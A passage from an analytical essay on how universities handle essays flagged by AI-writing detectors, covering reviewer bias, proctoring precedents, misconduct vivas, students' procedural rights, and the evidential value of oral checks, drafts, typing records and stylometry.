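Suspecting AI use can also change how good a reviewer thinks the writing is. The admissions officers in Isley and colleagues' study gave lower ratings to essays they suspected were AI-written, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and GPTZero's classification. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) cites experiments by Fiedler and Döpke on German theses, in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-written, even when the labels were wrong. These results support Bassett and colleagues' concern that a flag can bias how a teacher reads an essay.

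### The precedent of remote exam proctoring

All of this assumes that someone reviews the flag. Universities had already tried a similar arrangement with remote exams, where software watched students through their webcams and flagged suspicious behaviour for staff to check. In May 2021, ProctorU, a large American proctoring company, announced that it would stop selling services that relied on AI alone. According to its data, schools reviewed only about 11% of the sessions the software had flagged (ProctorU, 2021).

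ProctorU gave examples of flags that a trained person would dismiss at once, such as a student rubbing their eyes or a barking dog. It also estimated that an instructor would need nine hours, or just 3.6 minutes per student, to review the recordings of a one-hour exam for 150 students. Few instructors have nine spare hours after every exam. In *AI-only proctoring is risky and doesn’t work*, ProctorU's chief executive, McFarland (2021), added that when institutions did check flags, they often did so incorrectly.

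The company had a commercial interest in this conclusion, since it also sold live proctoring by people. But independent auditors had found something similar at the University of Iowa, which used a different company's software, Proctorio. Miller (2020), in *Iowa universities plugging holes in massive transition to online*, reports that 73% of instructors declined the university's offer to have a central department review the alerts. In those instructors' courses, somebody reviewed only 14% of alerts, compared with over 90% in courses where the department did the reviewing.

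Proctorio's defence resembled that of today's AI-detector vendors. EFF, an American digital rights group, quotes the company as saying that its software left all decisions about exam integrity to the institution. EFF called this blame-shifting and cited ProctorU's finding as evidence that the human check often didn't happen.

Nothing happens to a student whose alert nobody opens, so the Iowa auditors worried mainly that cheating would go undetected. An unreviewed detection score is more dangerous if the instructor has already seen it, because it can still affect the student's mark.

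### Making the review more reliable

Having reviewers judge the work before they see the score should protect their first impression, but it doesn't teach them how to combine that impression with the score. The Danish physicians recorded a judgement before they saw any signal and still showed correlation neglect. Some of the radiologists in Agarwal and colleagues' study also read each X-ray before seeing the AI prediction, and the estimates of their mistakes come partly from those readings.

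A stronger version keeps the score out of the reviewer's decision. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to the radiologist alone or to the AI alone. A school that left cases to the detector alone would be making automatic decisions. It could instead use the score only to select essays for review, then have someone who hasn't seen the score decide from the other evidence. If the detector is accurate, this discards useful information, so more students who used AI will go undetected. It also works only if the essays sent for review include some unflagged ones, since otherwise the reviewer knows that every essay has a high score.

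The reviewer also needs evidence that the detector didn't have. In the radiology experiment, the clinical history helped radiologists, but the AI prediction didn't. A student's drafts and version history are the nearest equivalent, because they show how the student produced the text. The benefit in radiology was small, but an X-ray already contains most of what a radiologist needs, while a finished essay contains much less of what a reviewer needs to tell who wrote it.

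The most impressive result comes from using several reviewers. Russell and colleagues' five experts varied widely individually, but their majority vote was wrong on only one of the 300 articles and never flagged a human-written article as AI-generated. The test included only 150 human-written articles, so the vote's true false positive rate could still be as high as 2%.

This gain depends on the reviewers being skilled and independent. If five reviewers each wrongly suspect 5% of human essays and their mistakes are unrelated, a majority will wrongly suspect about 0.1%. If they all distrust the same polished style, the majority's rate stays at 5%. If each wrongly suspects 52%, as Russell and colleagues' inexperienced readers did, a majority vote raises the rate slightly, to about 54%. Reviewers who all see the same ranking, as at Purdue, are more likely to share mistakes.

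Giving the work to trained central staff at least ensures that someone does it. After the audit, the University of Iowa made departmental review the default. McFarland says trained proctors cut incidents reaching faculty by 85%, but this is the company's own figure, and it doesn't show how many of the dismissed incidents involved no misconduct. A central team can also build experience with flagged work, though it won't know the student as the instructor does.

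Warnings like the ones vendors already give seem less likely to help much. In Monash University's *Study finds people more likely to trust AI than humans*, Megalokonomou, one of the researchers behind the Greek experiment, says, "It's not enough to just tell people AI can be wrong." She argues that people need to see how and when their own judgement is likely to fail, and the team is developing a training programme. *How Context Shapes Teachers’ Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes a registered trial that compares an AI grade alone, the same grade with an explanation, and no AI grade. The trial will measure how teachers grade without a number to anchor on, which the first experiment could not.

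A university could test its own reviewers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, measured automation bias by counting how often they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one after incorrect AI advice. A university could do the same with essays that students wrote under supervision. Reviewers would judge each essay without a score, then judge it again after seeing a falsely high one. The share of correct judgements they reversed would be an estimate of how often a wrong score misleads them.

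## How follow-up meetings and oral checks are run

A reviewer who only reads a flagged essay has little evidence beyond the text the detector already scored, so universities usually tell staff to talk to the student as well. The full process starts with an informal conversation with the instructor, followed by an interview or viva about the work and then a hearing before a misconduct panel. Many cases skip a step or end early.

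### The first conversation

The instructor normally calls the first meeting. In Saint Leo University's *Academic Integrity Interview* (2025), a template for staff, the meeting is for gathering information, and the student explains how they did the work before anyone decides whether to take the matter further. Oxford College of Emory University's *Talking with a student about academic integrity concerns* advises instructors to prepare by reviewing the assignment and asking themselves what they believe happened. This preparation matters more when a detector score prompted the suspicion, because the score alone gives the student nothing specific to answer.

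*A follow-up oral process interview*, written by Koenders and Hsiao for teachers at Utrecht University, gives an example of a follow-up conversation that goes badly. A teacher suspects three students of using AI and asks each about it. Two admit it and have to improve and resubmit their essays. The third denies it and gets a normal grade. The teacher doesn't know whether the third student told the truth, and hasn't spoken to other students who may also have used AI. Making the two students redo their work may also have been a penalty, which the university's Board of Examiners might have needed to approve.

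Evans and Levine, in *‘We Need to Talk About Your Assignment’*, explain that Australian courts don't require a university to speak to a student before making a formal allegation, or to follow the rules of procedural fairness if it does. Those rules include telling the student the allegation and hearing their response before deciding. Courts look at the process as a whole and reason that a referral does no harm by itself, since the student can respond later.

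Evans and Levine, who wrote before ChatGPT existed, think this underestimates the harm. In one of their cases, a law student named Scott Richardson gave a classmate a draft, and the classmate copied it. Both students faced an allegation of misconduct before anyone asked for their side. A university appeals committee set aside the finding against Richardson, but he later had to go to the Supreme Court of Tasmania to defend his right to practise law, and he won. Evans and Levine want universities to require a conversation before any referral. Their argument is even stronger where an instructor can lower the mark straight after the conversation, because the student may never get a later hearing.

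### Interviews and formal vivas

If doubts remain, the institution may hold a more structured meeting. At the University of Western Australia, a staff member with grounds for suspicion offers the student an interview to discuss the evidence, including anything the student wants to add. According to the university's *Oral interview explained*, the staff member can also consider mitigating circumstances, such as inexperience, and aggravating ones, such as earlier misconduct. If the concern is about an online exam, staff may also question the student on the course material.

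Examiners for a master's research project at Imperial College London can interview a student about their report or code for up to 30 minutes. The rules in *Authenticity Interview* allow this at any stage, even after the examiners have released a provisional mark.

Other institutions reserve the oral check for suspected misconduct that they can't otherwise prove. Aberystwyth University's *Interview to determine Authenticity of Work* lets the chair of the examination board call an interview when staff doubt that the work is the student's own but have no documents to show it. Sotheby's Institute of Art's *Viva Voce for Suspected Academic Malpractice* (2023) has a similar rule, based on the University of Manchester's, and the Head of Quality must approve each viva. *Academic Misconduct Viva Voce*, from the London conservatoire Trinity Laban, allows a viva after any suspicion of collusion, commissioned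 work or improper AI use.

| Oral check | Who questions the student | Notes and drafts | If doubts remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Koenders and Hsiao | The teacher | Teacher may ask about changes between drafts | Report to the Board of Examiners |
| University of Western Australia | A member of academic staff | Student may add evidence | Decision on all the evidence |
| Imperial, *Authenticity Interview* | One or more examiners | None allowed | Mark may change |
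| Aberystwyth University | An independent chair and a subject expert, normally the marker | Student may submit drafts | Misconduct panel |
| Trinity Laban | Two teaching staff, at least one a subject specialist | Allowed, with a copy of the work | Penalty, or a panel for the most serious cases |
| Sotheby's Institute of Art | Two academic staff, normally including the marker | Student must bring them | Tribunal hearing |

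A marker who joins the meeting knows the subject but may already have made up their mind about the case. Aberystwyth balances the marker with an independent chair, and Trinity Laban tries to include a marker who has never taught the student.

Students get very different amounts of warning. Sotheby's gives ten working days' notice and written reasons for the viva. In a case at Erasmus University Rotterdam, the examination board sent a student an invitation on 17 June 2024 and questioned her two days later. She first saw the detailed reports, including a high Turnitin AI score for a group assignment, at the meeting. The board explained that students had panicked when they received such reports without context. The university's appeals board accepted this because the student had known the subject of the meeting, received the documents afterwards and could respond before the decision (Erasmus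 University Rotterdam, 2025).

That is a weak reason for withholding the evidence, since the board could have sent the reports with an explanation. A better reason would be that a student who knows exactly what to expect can rehearse, but an institution can share the score and the suspicious passages in advance without sharing its questions.

Students can often bring someone to these meetings, though at Sotheby's the companion may only observe. At Aberystwyth, a students' union adviser can represent the student, but lawyers normally can't attend, according to the union's *Interviews to Determine Authenticity of Work*.

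Aberystwyth, Trinity Laban and Sotheby's all keep a written record, and Sotheby's must give the student a copy. In one complaint to the OIA, a university had held a viva after Turnitin flagged an international student's assignment, and its misconduct panel later said the student had admitted using AI to translate and paraphrase. The transcript contained no such admission; the student had said they used Google to look up synonyms. With only a summary of the viva, the student would have found it much harder to show that the panel was wrong. Koenders and Hsiao recommend recording the interview but storing the recording only if there is a suspicion of fraud.

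If the panel accepts that the student wrote the work, Aberystwyth marks it as usual, and Trinity Laban keeps the allegation off the student's file. If the panel isn't convinced, Aberystwyth and Sotheby's can't penalise the student for a poor interview alone, and they must send the student to a further hearing if the student still denies misconduct. At Trinity Laban, the registrar can set the penalty in all but the most serious cases, so the viva comes closer to deciding the outcome there.

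### What the questions test

Examiners mostly ask about the content of the work, the choices behind it and how the student produced it. The examples below adapt questions from Koenders and Hsiao and from Trinity Laban.

| Kind | Sample questions | What they test |
|---|---|---|
| Content | What does this paragraph mean? What is your main argument? | Whether the student understands the work |
| Choices | Why did you pick this topic? How did you weigh the opposing arguments? | Whether the student made the decisions behind it |
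| Process | Where did you find this source? What changed after your first draft? | Whether the student did the research and writing |

Webb-Davies imagines two students. The one who dictated original ideas and let AI phrase them should do well on questions about content and choices, and only questions about process would reveal the AI's role. The one who took ideas from AI and reworded them might be able to explain the content after reviewing it, but would probably struggle to say why the essay makes one argument and not another. An examiner who asks only about content could therefore clear both. Staff can also compare answers about process with drafts and file histories.

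If the assignment allowed some AI use, examiners also need to ask how the student used it. Koenders and Hsiao suggest asking which rewrites the AI proposed and how the student decided which to accept. An honest student can answer these questions without embarrassment if the rules were clear.

The wording of the questions also matters. If a teacher asks, "Your essay argues that technology does more good than harm, doesn't it?", a student who has never read the essay can simply agree. Koenders and Hsiao warn against such leading questions. They also warn against vague ones, such as asking what else the student can say about the paper, because these invite guesswork.

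Questions must also be ones that a genuine author could answer. Imperial's examiners don't expect students to remember exact programming syntax, but do expect them to explain why they chose a method and how the parts of the work fit together. That seems fair for a research project that took months, but asking about every source in a short essay from two months ago is less obviously fair. At Sotheby's, the viva normally takes place within 30 days of the feedback deadline, and staff may ask students to explain any "elaborate vocabulary". This is a reasonable test of understanding, but a student who found a word in a thesaurus may fail it despite having written the essay.

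Examiners may still misjudge who wrote the work from such answers. Koenders and Hsiao tell teachers that they can never be completely sure.

### Checking learning and questioning a suspect

Teachers can ask the same questions to check learning or to investigate suspected misconduct, but the answers have different consequences. A poor answer in a learning check shows the teacher what to explain again or lowers the student's mark, while in a misconduct investigation it becomes evidence of dishonesty. Koenders and Hsiao therefore want teachers to decide on the purpose beforehand and tell the student. For drafts and logbooks, they recommend open conversations that also serve as feedback.

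Institutions often don't clearly separate follow-up meetings from oral checks. At the Brussels university VUB, a suspected student has to give an oral explanation, and "if someone slips up there, they've been caught". Trinity Laban holds vivas only for students it suspects, but treats a refusal like a missed exam. It offers three dates, and a student who declines them all, or doesn't reply within ten working days, gets zero for the assignment. At Sotheby's, the panel may reach its own judgement if the student doesn't attend.

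Students at the University of Western Australia can decline an oral interview. The investigation then continues without it, and the student can appeal the outcome, according to the university's *Attending and disputing an oral interview*. Declining is still risky because the student gives up an early chance to explain a score that may be wrong. In an appeal decision from Maastricht University (2026), a Turnitin score of 21% led to an invitation to discuss suspected fraud. The student didn't attend, and the university found fraud based on the score and other grounds.

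There is nevertheless an argument for giving students a right to silence. Activist Rights' *Students’ rights*, an Australian legal guide, advises students who may face disciplinary charges to treat questions from university staff like questions from the police, and decline to answer. Staff can use a student's answers to justify punishment, and a nervous student may say something careless or feel unable to refuse to answer.

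The Rotterdam student made a legal version of this argument. She said that the examination board should have told her at the start of the meeting that she didn't have to answer, as Dutch administrative law required, and that she had felt obliged to respond. The board replied that it had given this warning in the invitation and orally, and that no warning was necessary anyway because it had imposed a corrective measure, not a punishment. The term "corrective measure" fits the cancelled mark she received for plagiarism in a second assignment better than the reprimand she received over AI use.

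The appeals board rejected her argument because the invitation had told her that she didn't have to answer, she had asked for a meeting herself, and she had revealed nothing incriminating that the examination board didn't already know. The appeals board therefore didn't have to decide what should happen when a student who hasn't been warned incriminates herself. As a precaution, it began its own hearing by telling her that she didn't have to answer.

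Admitting AI use can lead to a heavy penalty. In another OIA case, a student told examiners during a viva that they had used AI to help write their dissertation, and received a zero. The student complained that they had got no credit for admitting it. The OIA found the penalty proportionate, noting that the student had not declared the AI use on the required form and had already been through a misconduct process. Sotheby's gives students more reason to be honest, because staff can let a student who admits a first offence in an essay rewrite it for a capped mark.

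A right to silence makes little sense when an oral check is part of the assessment, because a student who won't answer exam questions can't expect marks for them. It makes more sense when the institution calls in only students it suspects and a finding will go on their record. In that case, a university could tell students that they may decline and that it won't count silence as evidence of guilt, but that it will decide on whatever other evidence it has. Trinity Laban's automatic zero wouldn't meet that standard, since a student can lose all their marks without anyone showing that they cheated.

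### The Irish recommendation

In December 2025, Ireland's Higher Education Authority, the state body that regulates universities and colleges, proposed giving oral checks much more weight. Its national framework, *Generative AI in Higher Education Teaching & Learning* (O'Sullivan, Lowry and colleagues, 2025), advises every institution to set up an "oral assessment safeguard". Staff could use an oral check to establish who wrote a piece of work, even if the course does not provide for one, and the outcome would take precedence over the written work. The framework presents this as an alternative to unreliable detectors, whose results it says should not determine a misconduct case.

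This would give strong protection to a falsely flagged student who explains the essay well, because the conversation would outweigh the score. But a poor half-hour conversation could also outweigh a good essay. At Aberystwyth, a student who interviews badly at least gets another hearing, where a panel can consider drafts and other evidence. The Irish framework calls for "evidence-based evaluation consistent with natural justice", but its recommendation on oral checks doesn't specify how much notice students should get or what counts as a convincing performance.

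The framework also leaves open which students staff should question. The headline of The Irish Times' *Students suspected of AI misuse to face in-person interviews under new recommendations* refers to suspected students, but the article also reports that such interviews could become a routine part of assessment. The framework is advisory, and each institution can write its own rules. An institution that adopts the interviews should at least announce them before students start the assignment, so that they know to keep their drafts and be ready to discuss them.

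### Adjustments for disabled, anxious and second-language students

Some students speak less easily than they write, and this matters more when an oral check counts for more. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn’t competence* (Hurst, 2026) argues that vivas will penalise students who stammer if examiners mark fluency instead of understanding. *AI has universities talking about oral assessment* (Wright and Ji, 2026) warns that universities may reward students who already speak well without teaching the others to do so. The Hogeschool van Amsterdam, a university of applied sciences, advises its staff that moving entirely to oral exams would limit fraud but make assessment less inclusive and less valid.

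Anyone under suspicion can become anxious, and Koenders and Hsiao note that anxiety can impair thinking. They recommend telling students in advance why the interview is taking place, how long it will last and what will happen to the results. This won't be enough for some students, such as the autistic student whose complaint the OIA upheld, who couldn't attend the panel.

Sotheby's promises reasonable adjustments for disabilities, long-term medical conditions and specific learning difficulties, and invites students to request what they need when it calls them to a viva. It can also hold the viva remotely in some circumstances. Brumby, Cox and colleagues (2025), in *Sampled vivas are pivotal in combating AI cheating*, propose flexible scheduling or recorded answers for students with language barriers or anxiety, as well as those with disabilities. Recording answers gives students time to think,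 but without supervision they could also use that time to consult an AI model. Letting them answer in writing under supervision would avoid that problem.

Comparing students' speech with their writing puts second-language students at particular risk of being wrongly suspected. In another Maastricht University appeal, a tutor spoke to a student whose work had received a Turnitin score of 100%. The university argued that she wrote far better than she spoke. That may be a sign of AI use, but people writing in a second language can also use dictionaries, get feedback and revise repeatedly. Examiners learn more by asking what a paragraph means and accepting a correct answer in simple English. Letting students keep the essay in front of them, as Trinity Laban does and Imperial does not, also helps those who understand their argument but can't quickly recall the terms they used.

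### Staff time and random checks

A formal viva takes a lot of staff time. At Trinity Laban, two academics ask the questions, and the registrar or a nominee keeps the record and advises on procedure. A half-hour meeting would therefore take an hour and a half of staff time, not counting the time to read the work and write the report. If a detector flagged 1,500 of a university's 10,000 essays, holding a viva for each would take 2,250 staff hours.

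*Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* (2025) proposes a simulator that uses a language model to conduct virtual vivas. This could save time, but if staff also relied on the model to judge the answers, they would be replacing one automatic score with another.

Some institutions are making oral checks routine instead of reserving them for students under suspicion. Times Higher Education's *Business schools bring back oral defences as student AI use rises* (2026) describes deans experimenting with new forms of assessment because they fear that students are letting AI think for them. Brumby and colleagues consider vivas for every student close to impossible at most universities, and suggest selecting perhaps 10%, who would be told shortly beforehand. Koenders and Hsiao suggest selecting 5% to 20% at random after submission and before grading, for example by the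 last digit of the student number. Their interview doesn't affect the grade unless it raises a suspicion and the teacher reports it.

Choosing students at random means that no one is called in because of a detection score, but it finds far fewer cases of AI use. Suppose 30 of the 300 students in a course submitted AI-written essays. Interviewing a random 10% of the course would reach, on average, three of those students and 27 honest ones. A detector that catches 90% of AI-written essays and wrongly flags 1% of the others would also lead to about 30 interviews, but with 27 of the students who used AI and about three honest ones. Either way, half-hour interviews would take one examiner about 15 hours.

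If students are randomly selected for interviews on each assignment with a 10% chance, a student who uses AI for ten assignments has about a 65% chance of being interviewed on at least one of them. Random checks may also deter students who know how to evade detectors, because running an essay through a humanizer doesn't reduce the chance of being selected.

Imperial selects some students at random and others because of something in their work, and tells them all that an invitation doesn't imply suspicion. If it also didn't tell examiners why each student was invited, they would have no particular reason to expect guilt. They would also regularly hear honest students hesitate, forget a source or explain a paragraph badly. Examiners who question only suspects may mistake these for signs of cheating.

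## How well oral checks and other evidence show who wrote the work

An oral check helps a panel only if students who used AI fail it more often than students who wrote their own work. The likelihood ratio of a failed check is the first group's failure rate divided by the second's. If 80% of both groups fail, the ratio is 1, and a failure is not evidence that a student used AI, however badly the student did.

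Nobody appears to have measured these two rates for student essays. A direct test would have some students write an essay and others submit one written by AI, then give everyone a week to prepare. An examiner who didn't know which students were in which group would question them, and the test would count how many in each group convinced the examiner that they wrote their essay. The existing studies are small, and most used written questions.

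### Questioning authors and non-authors

*greCAPTCHA* (Payan, Gyevnár and colleagues, 2026) came closest to measuring how well questioning people shows who wrote a paper. It tested 31 researchers on one of their own papers and on an unfamiliar paper they had received a day earlier. An AI system wrote eight questions about each paper, and the researchers had 15 minutes to type their answers, which the system graded out of 100. They averaged 49.7 on their own papers and 27.2 on the unfamiliar ones. A randomly chosen own-paper score would be higher than a randomly chosen unfamiliar-paper score about 90% of the time.

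That is a clear difference, but a school also needs a pass mark, and some students who wrote their own work will fall below it. Payan and colleagues put the best achievable error rate at around 20%, so about one in five of these students would fail. Even if every non-author failed, a failure would be only five times as likely for a non-author as for an author (a likelihood ratio of 5).

Three researchers, all junior, did worse on their own paper than on the unfamiliar one. Payan and colleagues think these three probably had real gaps in their knowledge, but they blame rigid grading for most of the errors overall. The grader rejected one researcher's account of something the researcher had invented. Others ran out of time or were asked about a co-author's work, which could also happen to a student questioned about a group assignment. A human examiner could have rephrased a question or accepted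 an unexpected answer.

Multiple-choice questions about facts in the paper barely separated authors from non-authors, because anyone could search the text for the answer. Excluding these questions raised the 90% figure to 93%. The remaining questions asked why the researchers had made a particular choice, what a background concept meant, or when the method would fail.

The non-authors had little reason to study the unfamiliar paper, but a student facing a misconduct finding has a strong reason to study an AI-written essay before the meeting. One researcher asked an AI model to explain the unfamiliar paper and still scored 1.3, compared with 51 on their own paper. Another recognised the topic as close to their own field, prepared for five minutes and scored 50.6, compared with 53.1 on their own paper. A student who has attended the course is probably more like the second researcher.

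### Remembering the words

Other studies have tested whether people remember what they wrote. For *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) had 54 people write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with no tools. Minutes later, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not quote accurately from their own essay, against 11% in each of the other groups, according to PPC Land's *Study reveals concerning cognitive effects of using ChatGPT for essay writing*. At those rates, a failure to quote accurately would be about 7.5 times as likely from someone who used ChatGPT as from someone who did not (the likelihood ratio).

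With 18 people in each group, however, 11% is two people, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1% to 35%. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) add in *Comment on* that the study's description of how quotations were matched to the essays is unclear, and that AI-written sentences may be harder to remember because they are more complex. They also doubt that reciting a sentence shows understanding. Kosmyna and colleagues also asked participants about their arguments, which is closer to what a viva tests, but did not report the results.

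*Authorship Verification Using Cloze Test with Large Language Models* (Foltýnek, Kancko and Rychlý, 2025) describes a test based on how well people remember their own wording. A program takes ten sentences from a document and blanks out one noun in each. It picks nouns that a language model ranks as plausible but not the most obvious, so that someone who didn't write the document will struggle to guess them. In a trial with 23 people, authors filled in 84% of the blanks correctly and non-authors 27%. If each answer were independent and correct at those rates, about 1% of authors would get five or fewer of the ten right, and about 3% of non-authors would get six or more.

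Those error rates are probably too low. The calculation assumes that all authors have equally good memories, and the trial did not account for how long ago they wrote their documents. The non-authors also had no reason to study the text.

In *How well do students know their writing?*, Quesnel and Stoesz (2025) tried a commercial quiz, Auth+, in a Canadian computer science course in 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Students had about three minutes to recognise their own sentences, spot altered ones and fill in missing words from their term papers. Of the 23 students with scores, 9 fell below the pass mark of 75%. Nobody verified that those nine had written their papers, but they had volunteered for a study of cheating detection. Quiz scores showed no relationship to the signs of cheating that graders noted, but they rose with students' ability to remember details from a short passage about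 a bank robbery.

In later laboratory experiments, Quesnel and Stoesz gave people the same quiz on text written by themselves, by someone else or by AI. Preliminary results suggest that people who first study a text they did not write can score high enough to pass as its author. However, a student who let AI phrase their own ideas could fail a test of wording.

### Honest authors who fail and AI users who pass

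Honest students may also fail because they don't fully understand their own work. Lehtinen, Lukkarinen and Haaranen (2021), in *Students Struggle to Explain Their Own Program Code*, asked students in an open online course to explain small programs they had just submitted, and a third struggled. None could have used ChatGPT, which did not exist yet. Some may have copied their code, but beginners can also get a program to work by trial and error without knowing why it works. Essay writers can likewise repeat a textbook's explanation without fully understanding it.

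A student who used AI may still know the subject well. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 210 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a new topic and write an essay on it. Some were randomly allowed to use AI. Those students then scored about 6 percentage points higher on a test taken without AI, and the advantage persisted a week later. Only 16% had used AI to draft text, so the result may not hold for students who let AI write the whole essay. But if an examiner asks only about the topic, a student who broke the rules could easily do better than one who followed them.

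Students can also learn an essay or program they didn't write well enough to discuss it. *The Failure of Plagiarism Detection in Competitive Programming* (2025) describes a course whose instructors usually hide the student's code during an interview, because clever cheaters can pick up enough from it quickly to seem to know it well. The instructors may also ask the student to rewrite a small part or solve a simpler version of the problem. Hiding the work makes the check harder for an AI user who hasn't prepared, but also for an honest student with a poor memory.

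Viva results also depend on the examiner. *Measuring Student Self-Assessment against Viva-Demonstrated Mastery in a Large First-Year Programming Course* (2026) calls them an "adequate but imperfect criterion" of mastery. Examiners questioned their own students, so nobody could tell whether a group did well because its students were able or because its examiner was lenient. Misconduct vivas have the same problem, and the consequences for students are more serious.

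Staff at the University of Limerick have tried to reduce wrongful failures while turning the Irish framework's recommendation into university policy. In *Oral assessment as a safeguard for academic integrity*, Benini, Kennedy and colleagues (2026) propose a "live review" in which examiners ask about the decisions behind the work but not new questions about the topic. Examiners may ask, for example, how the conclusion would change without a particular assumption. They should count a gap between the written work and the student's answers only if it is "substantial and systematic". This should protect nervous students and second-language speakers, but it will probably also let more AI users pass. Benini and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not entirely certain and mention concerns that students could get answers from wearable AI devices.

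### Combining a flag with an oral check

Suppose the odds are 10 to 1 that AI wrote a flagged essay, as in the earlier example with a base rate of 10%. Suppose also that 80% of AI users and 10% of honest authors fail the oral check. These failure rates are hypothetical, and the rate for honest authors is lower than most of the studies suggest.

A failed check multiplies the odds of AI use by 8 (80%/10%), giving 80 to 1. A passed check multiplies them by about 0.22 (20%/90%), giving 2.2 to 1, which is still a 69% chance of AI use. Of 99 flagged students, 90 used AI and 9 did not, so about 18 AI users and about 8 honest students pass the check.

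When AI use is rare, with a base rate of 1%, the same detector's flag is right only 47.6% of the time. Failing the check raises the probability of AI use to 88%, and passing lowers it to 17%.

These figures assume that honest students with flagged essays are no more likely to fail than other honest students, but they may well be. A student writing in a second language might use stock phrases that trigger a detector and also struggle to explain the essay aloud. An examiner who knows about the flag may read ordinary hesitation as a sign of guilt. Suppose 40% of honest flagged students fail instead of 10%, while the rate for AI users stays at 80%.

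| Chance of AI use after the flag | Honest flagged students who fail | Chance after failing | Chance after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90.9% | 10% | 98.8% | 69.0% |
| 90.9% | 40% | 95.2% | 76.9% |
| 47.6% | 10% | 87.9% | 16.8% |
| 47.6% | 40% | 64.5% | 23.3% |

If 47.6% of flags are correct and 40% of honest flagged students fail the check, more than a third of the students who fail are honest. If preparation also helped AI users enough that only 40% of them failed, the check would not help distinguish the two groups.

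A school that wants a pass to clear a student therefore needs a very good check. If the odds are 10 to 1 that the student used AI, and 90% of honest students pass, a pass makes innocence more likely than guilt only if the check catches more than 91% of AI users. A university can still drop every case in which the student passes, and has good reason to when a wrongful penalty is much worse than a missed case. But it should recognise that it is choosing which mistakes to accept, because a student who passes may still be more likely than not to have used AI.

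### Vivas run by AI

AI examiners could make oral checks cheap enough to give to every student. *Scalable and Personalized Oral Assessments Using Voice AI* (2026) describes a system at New York University's business school that questions students aloud about their work. Three language models grade the transcript separately, then revise their assessments based on one another's. The developers report how closely the models agree, but agreement doesn't show that a grade is right, especially after the models have shared their reasoning. Two groups of students are also too few to show whether the results would hold elsewhere.

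After four or five questions, the simulator in *Using LLMs to support assessment of student work in higher education* gives a score from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the student wrote the work. In the one published demonstration, a co-author of the study answered questions about an essay he had written at Oxford in 2012 and scored 95. Nobody tested the simulator on a person answering questions about someone else's essay, so an impostor might score just as high. The transcript would be more useful than the score, because a person could read the answers and the student could challenge the model's judgement of them. Students could paste in answers from another AI model, so the simulator's developers say the test must be supervised.

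### Drafts, version histories and typing records

Panels usually have evidence beyond a flag and an interview, such as drafts, earlier essays or references. Bassett and colleagues warn that confirmation bias will lead staff who have seen a flag to read such evidence as supporting it. That is a good criticism of how staff often read evidence, but the value of a particular piece still depends on how often it appears among AI users and among honest students with flagged work.

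Bassett and colleagues think it is unfair to penalise students for lacking a version history unless the assignment required one from the start. They also argue that version histories no longer verify authorship, because AI agents such as OpenAI's Operator can draft and revise a document over time, leaving a history that may look just like a person's.

A convincing draft history still counts in a student's favour as long as most AI users don't fake one. Suppose a course requires students to keep a history, and 90% of honest students have a convincing one. If only 15% of AI users do, a convincing history lowers the odds that a student used AI from 10 to 1 to 1.7 to 1, or a probability of 63%. If half of AI users have an agent produce one, the odds fall only to 5.6 to 1, or 85%. So as such agents become more common, an honest student's drafts will protect them less.

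Advance notice also makes a missing history stronger evidence of AI use. With the first set of figures, 85% of AI users and 10% of honest students have no convincing history, a likelihood ratio of 8.5. If the course gave no notice and half of the honest students lacked one, the ratio would be only 1.7. Bassett and colleagues go too far when they treat missing drafts as no evidence, but they are right about students who had no reason to keep any.

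Typing records are more detailed. Turnitin sells software that shows staff a playback of the drafts, along with pasted text, typing patterns and time spent. A large paste could come from ChatGPT or from the student's own notes. A student can avoid the paste by typing out an AI-written essay, but people tend to pause and revise less when copying than when composing. An AI agent that imitates those pauses and revisions would remove this clue too.

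Bassett and colleagues also worry that students who know software is recording every keystroke will write defensively and avoid experimenting. A less intrusive option is to use the oral check to ask about a few changes between drafts. A student whose AI agent produced the draft history would have to learn reasons for changes they never made. Honest students also forget their reasons, so failing to answer one question shouldn't count for much.

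### Past writing

Bassett and colleagues object that staff who compare a flagged essay with a student's earlier work notice differences and overlook ordinary explanations. Writing improves with feedback and changes with the subject, and a student may be ill, stressed or trying out a new style. No published standard determines how much change is suspicious.

Stylometry, the statistical comparison of writing styles, can give some evidence of who wrote a work, and it can apply the same measure to every student. *Authorship Impersonation via LLM Prompting does not Evade Authorship Verification Methods* (2026) tested whether AI text written to imitate a particular author could pass as that author's work under such methods. It mostly could not, and two of the methods rejected the imitations more reliably than they rejected writing by other people.

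Students are harder to compare than established authors. Crockett (2023), in *Forensic Assignment Stylometry*, notes that they are still developing their styles and write many types of assignment, often over several years. Ison (2020), in *Detection of online contract cheating through stylometry*, tested three readily available programs on simulated cases of students submitting other people's work. Average accuracy ranged from 33% to 88.9%, depending on the program.

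A change in a student's style doesn't show what caused it, since heavy editing by a friend or by permitted grammar software could have the same effect as AI. If AI also wrote the earlier essays, the new one will match them. The comparison is fairest when the student's other writing is recent, of the same type and produced under supervision, and when the person judging doesn't know which essay the detector flagged.

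### Style markers, second detectors and AI-written comparisons

Bassett and colleagues' charge of confirmation bias is strongest when staff search the flagged essay itself for supposed signs of AI. GPTZero's list of common AI phrases includes "therefore" and "in conclusion", which many students use. A reader's impression of style also tends to overlap with the detector's score, so a panel shouldn't count it as fully separate evidence.

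As Bassett and colleagues point out, a second detector can share the first one's mistakes. Suppose that, among essays the first detector flagged, the second also flags 90% of the AI-written ones and 50% of the honest ones. If the odds that a flagged essay is AI-written start at 10 to 1, agreement raises them only to 18 to 1, while disagreement lowers them to 2 to 1, a much larger change. In this example, the second detector is more useful for casting doubt on a flag than for confirming it, so a school that uses one should take disagreement seriously.

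Some instructors give the assignment to a chatbot and compare its answer with the student's. Bassett and colleagues object that the two may well have similar structures and arguments because they answer the same question under the same conventions. This is a good objection to relying on general resemblance, but a weaker one when the match is rare and specific, such as the same strange mistake. An instructor can check how rare the feature is by looking for it in work from before ChatGPT, though a match may also mean that students copied from each other.

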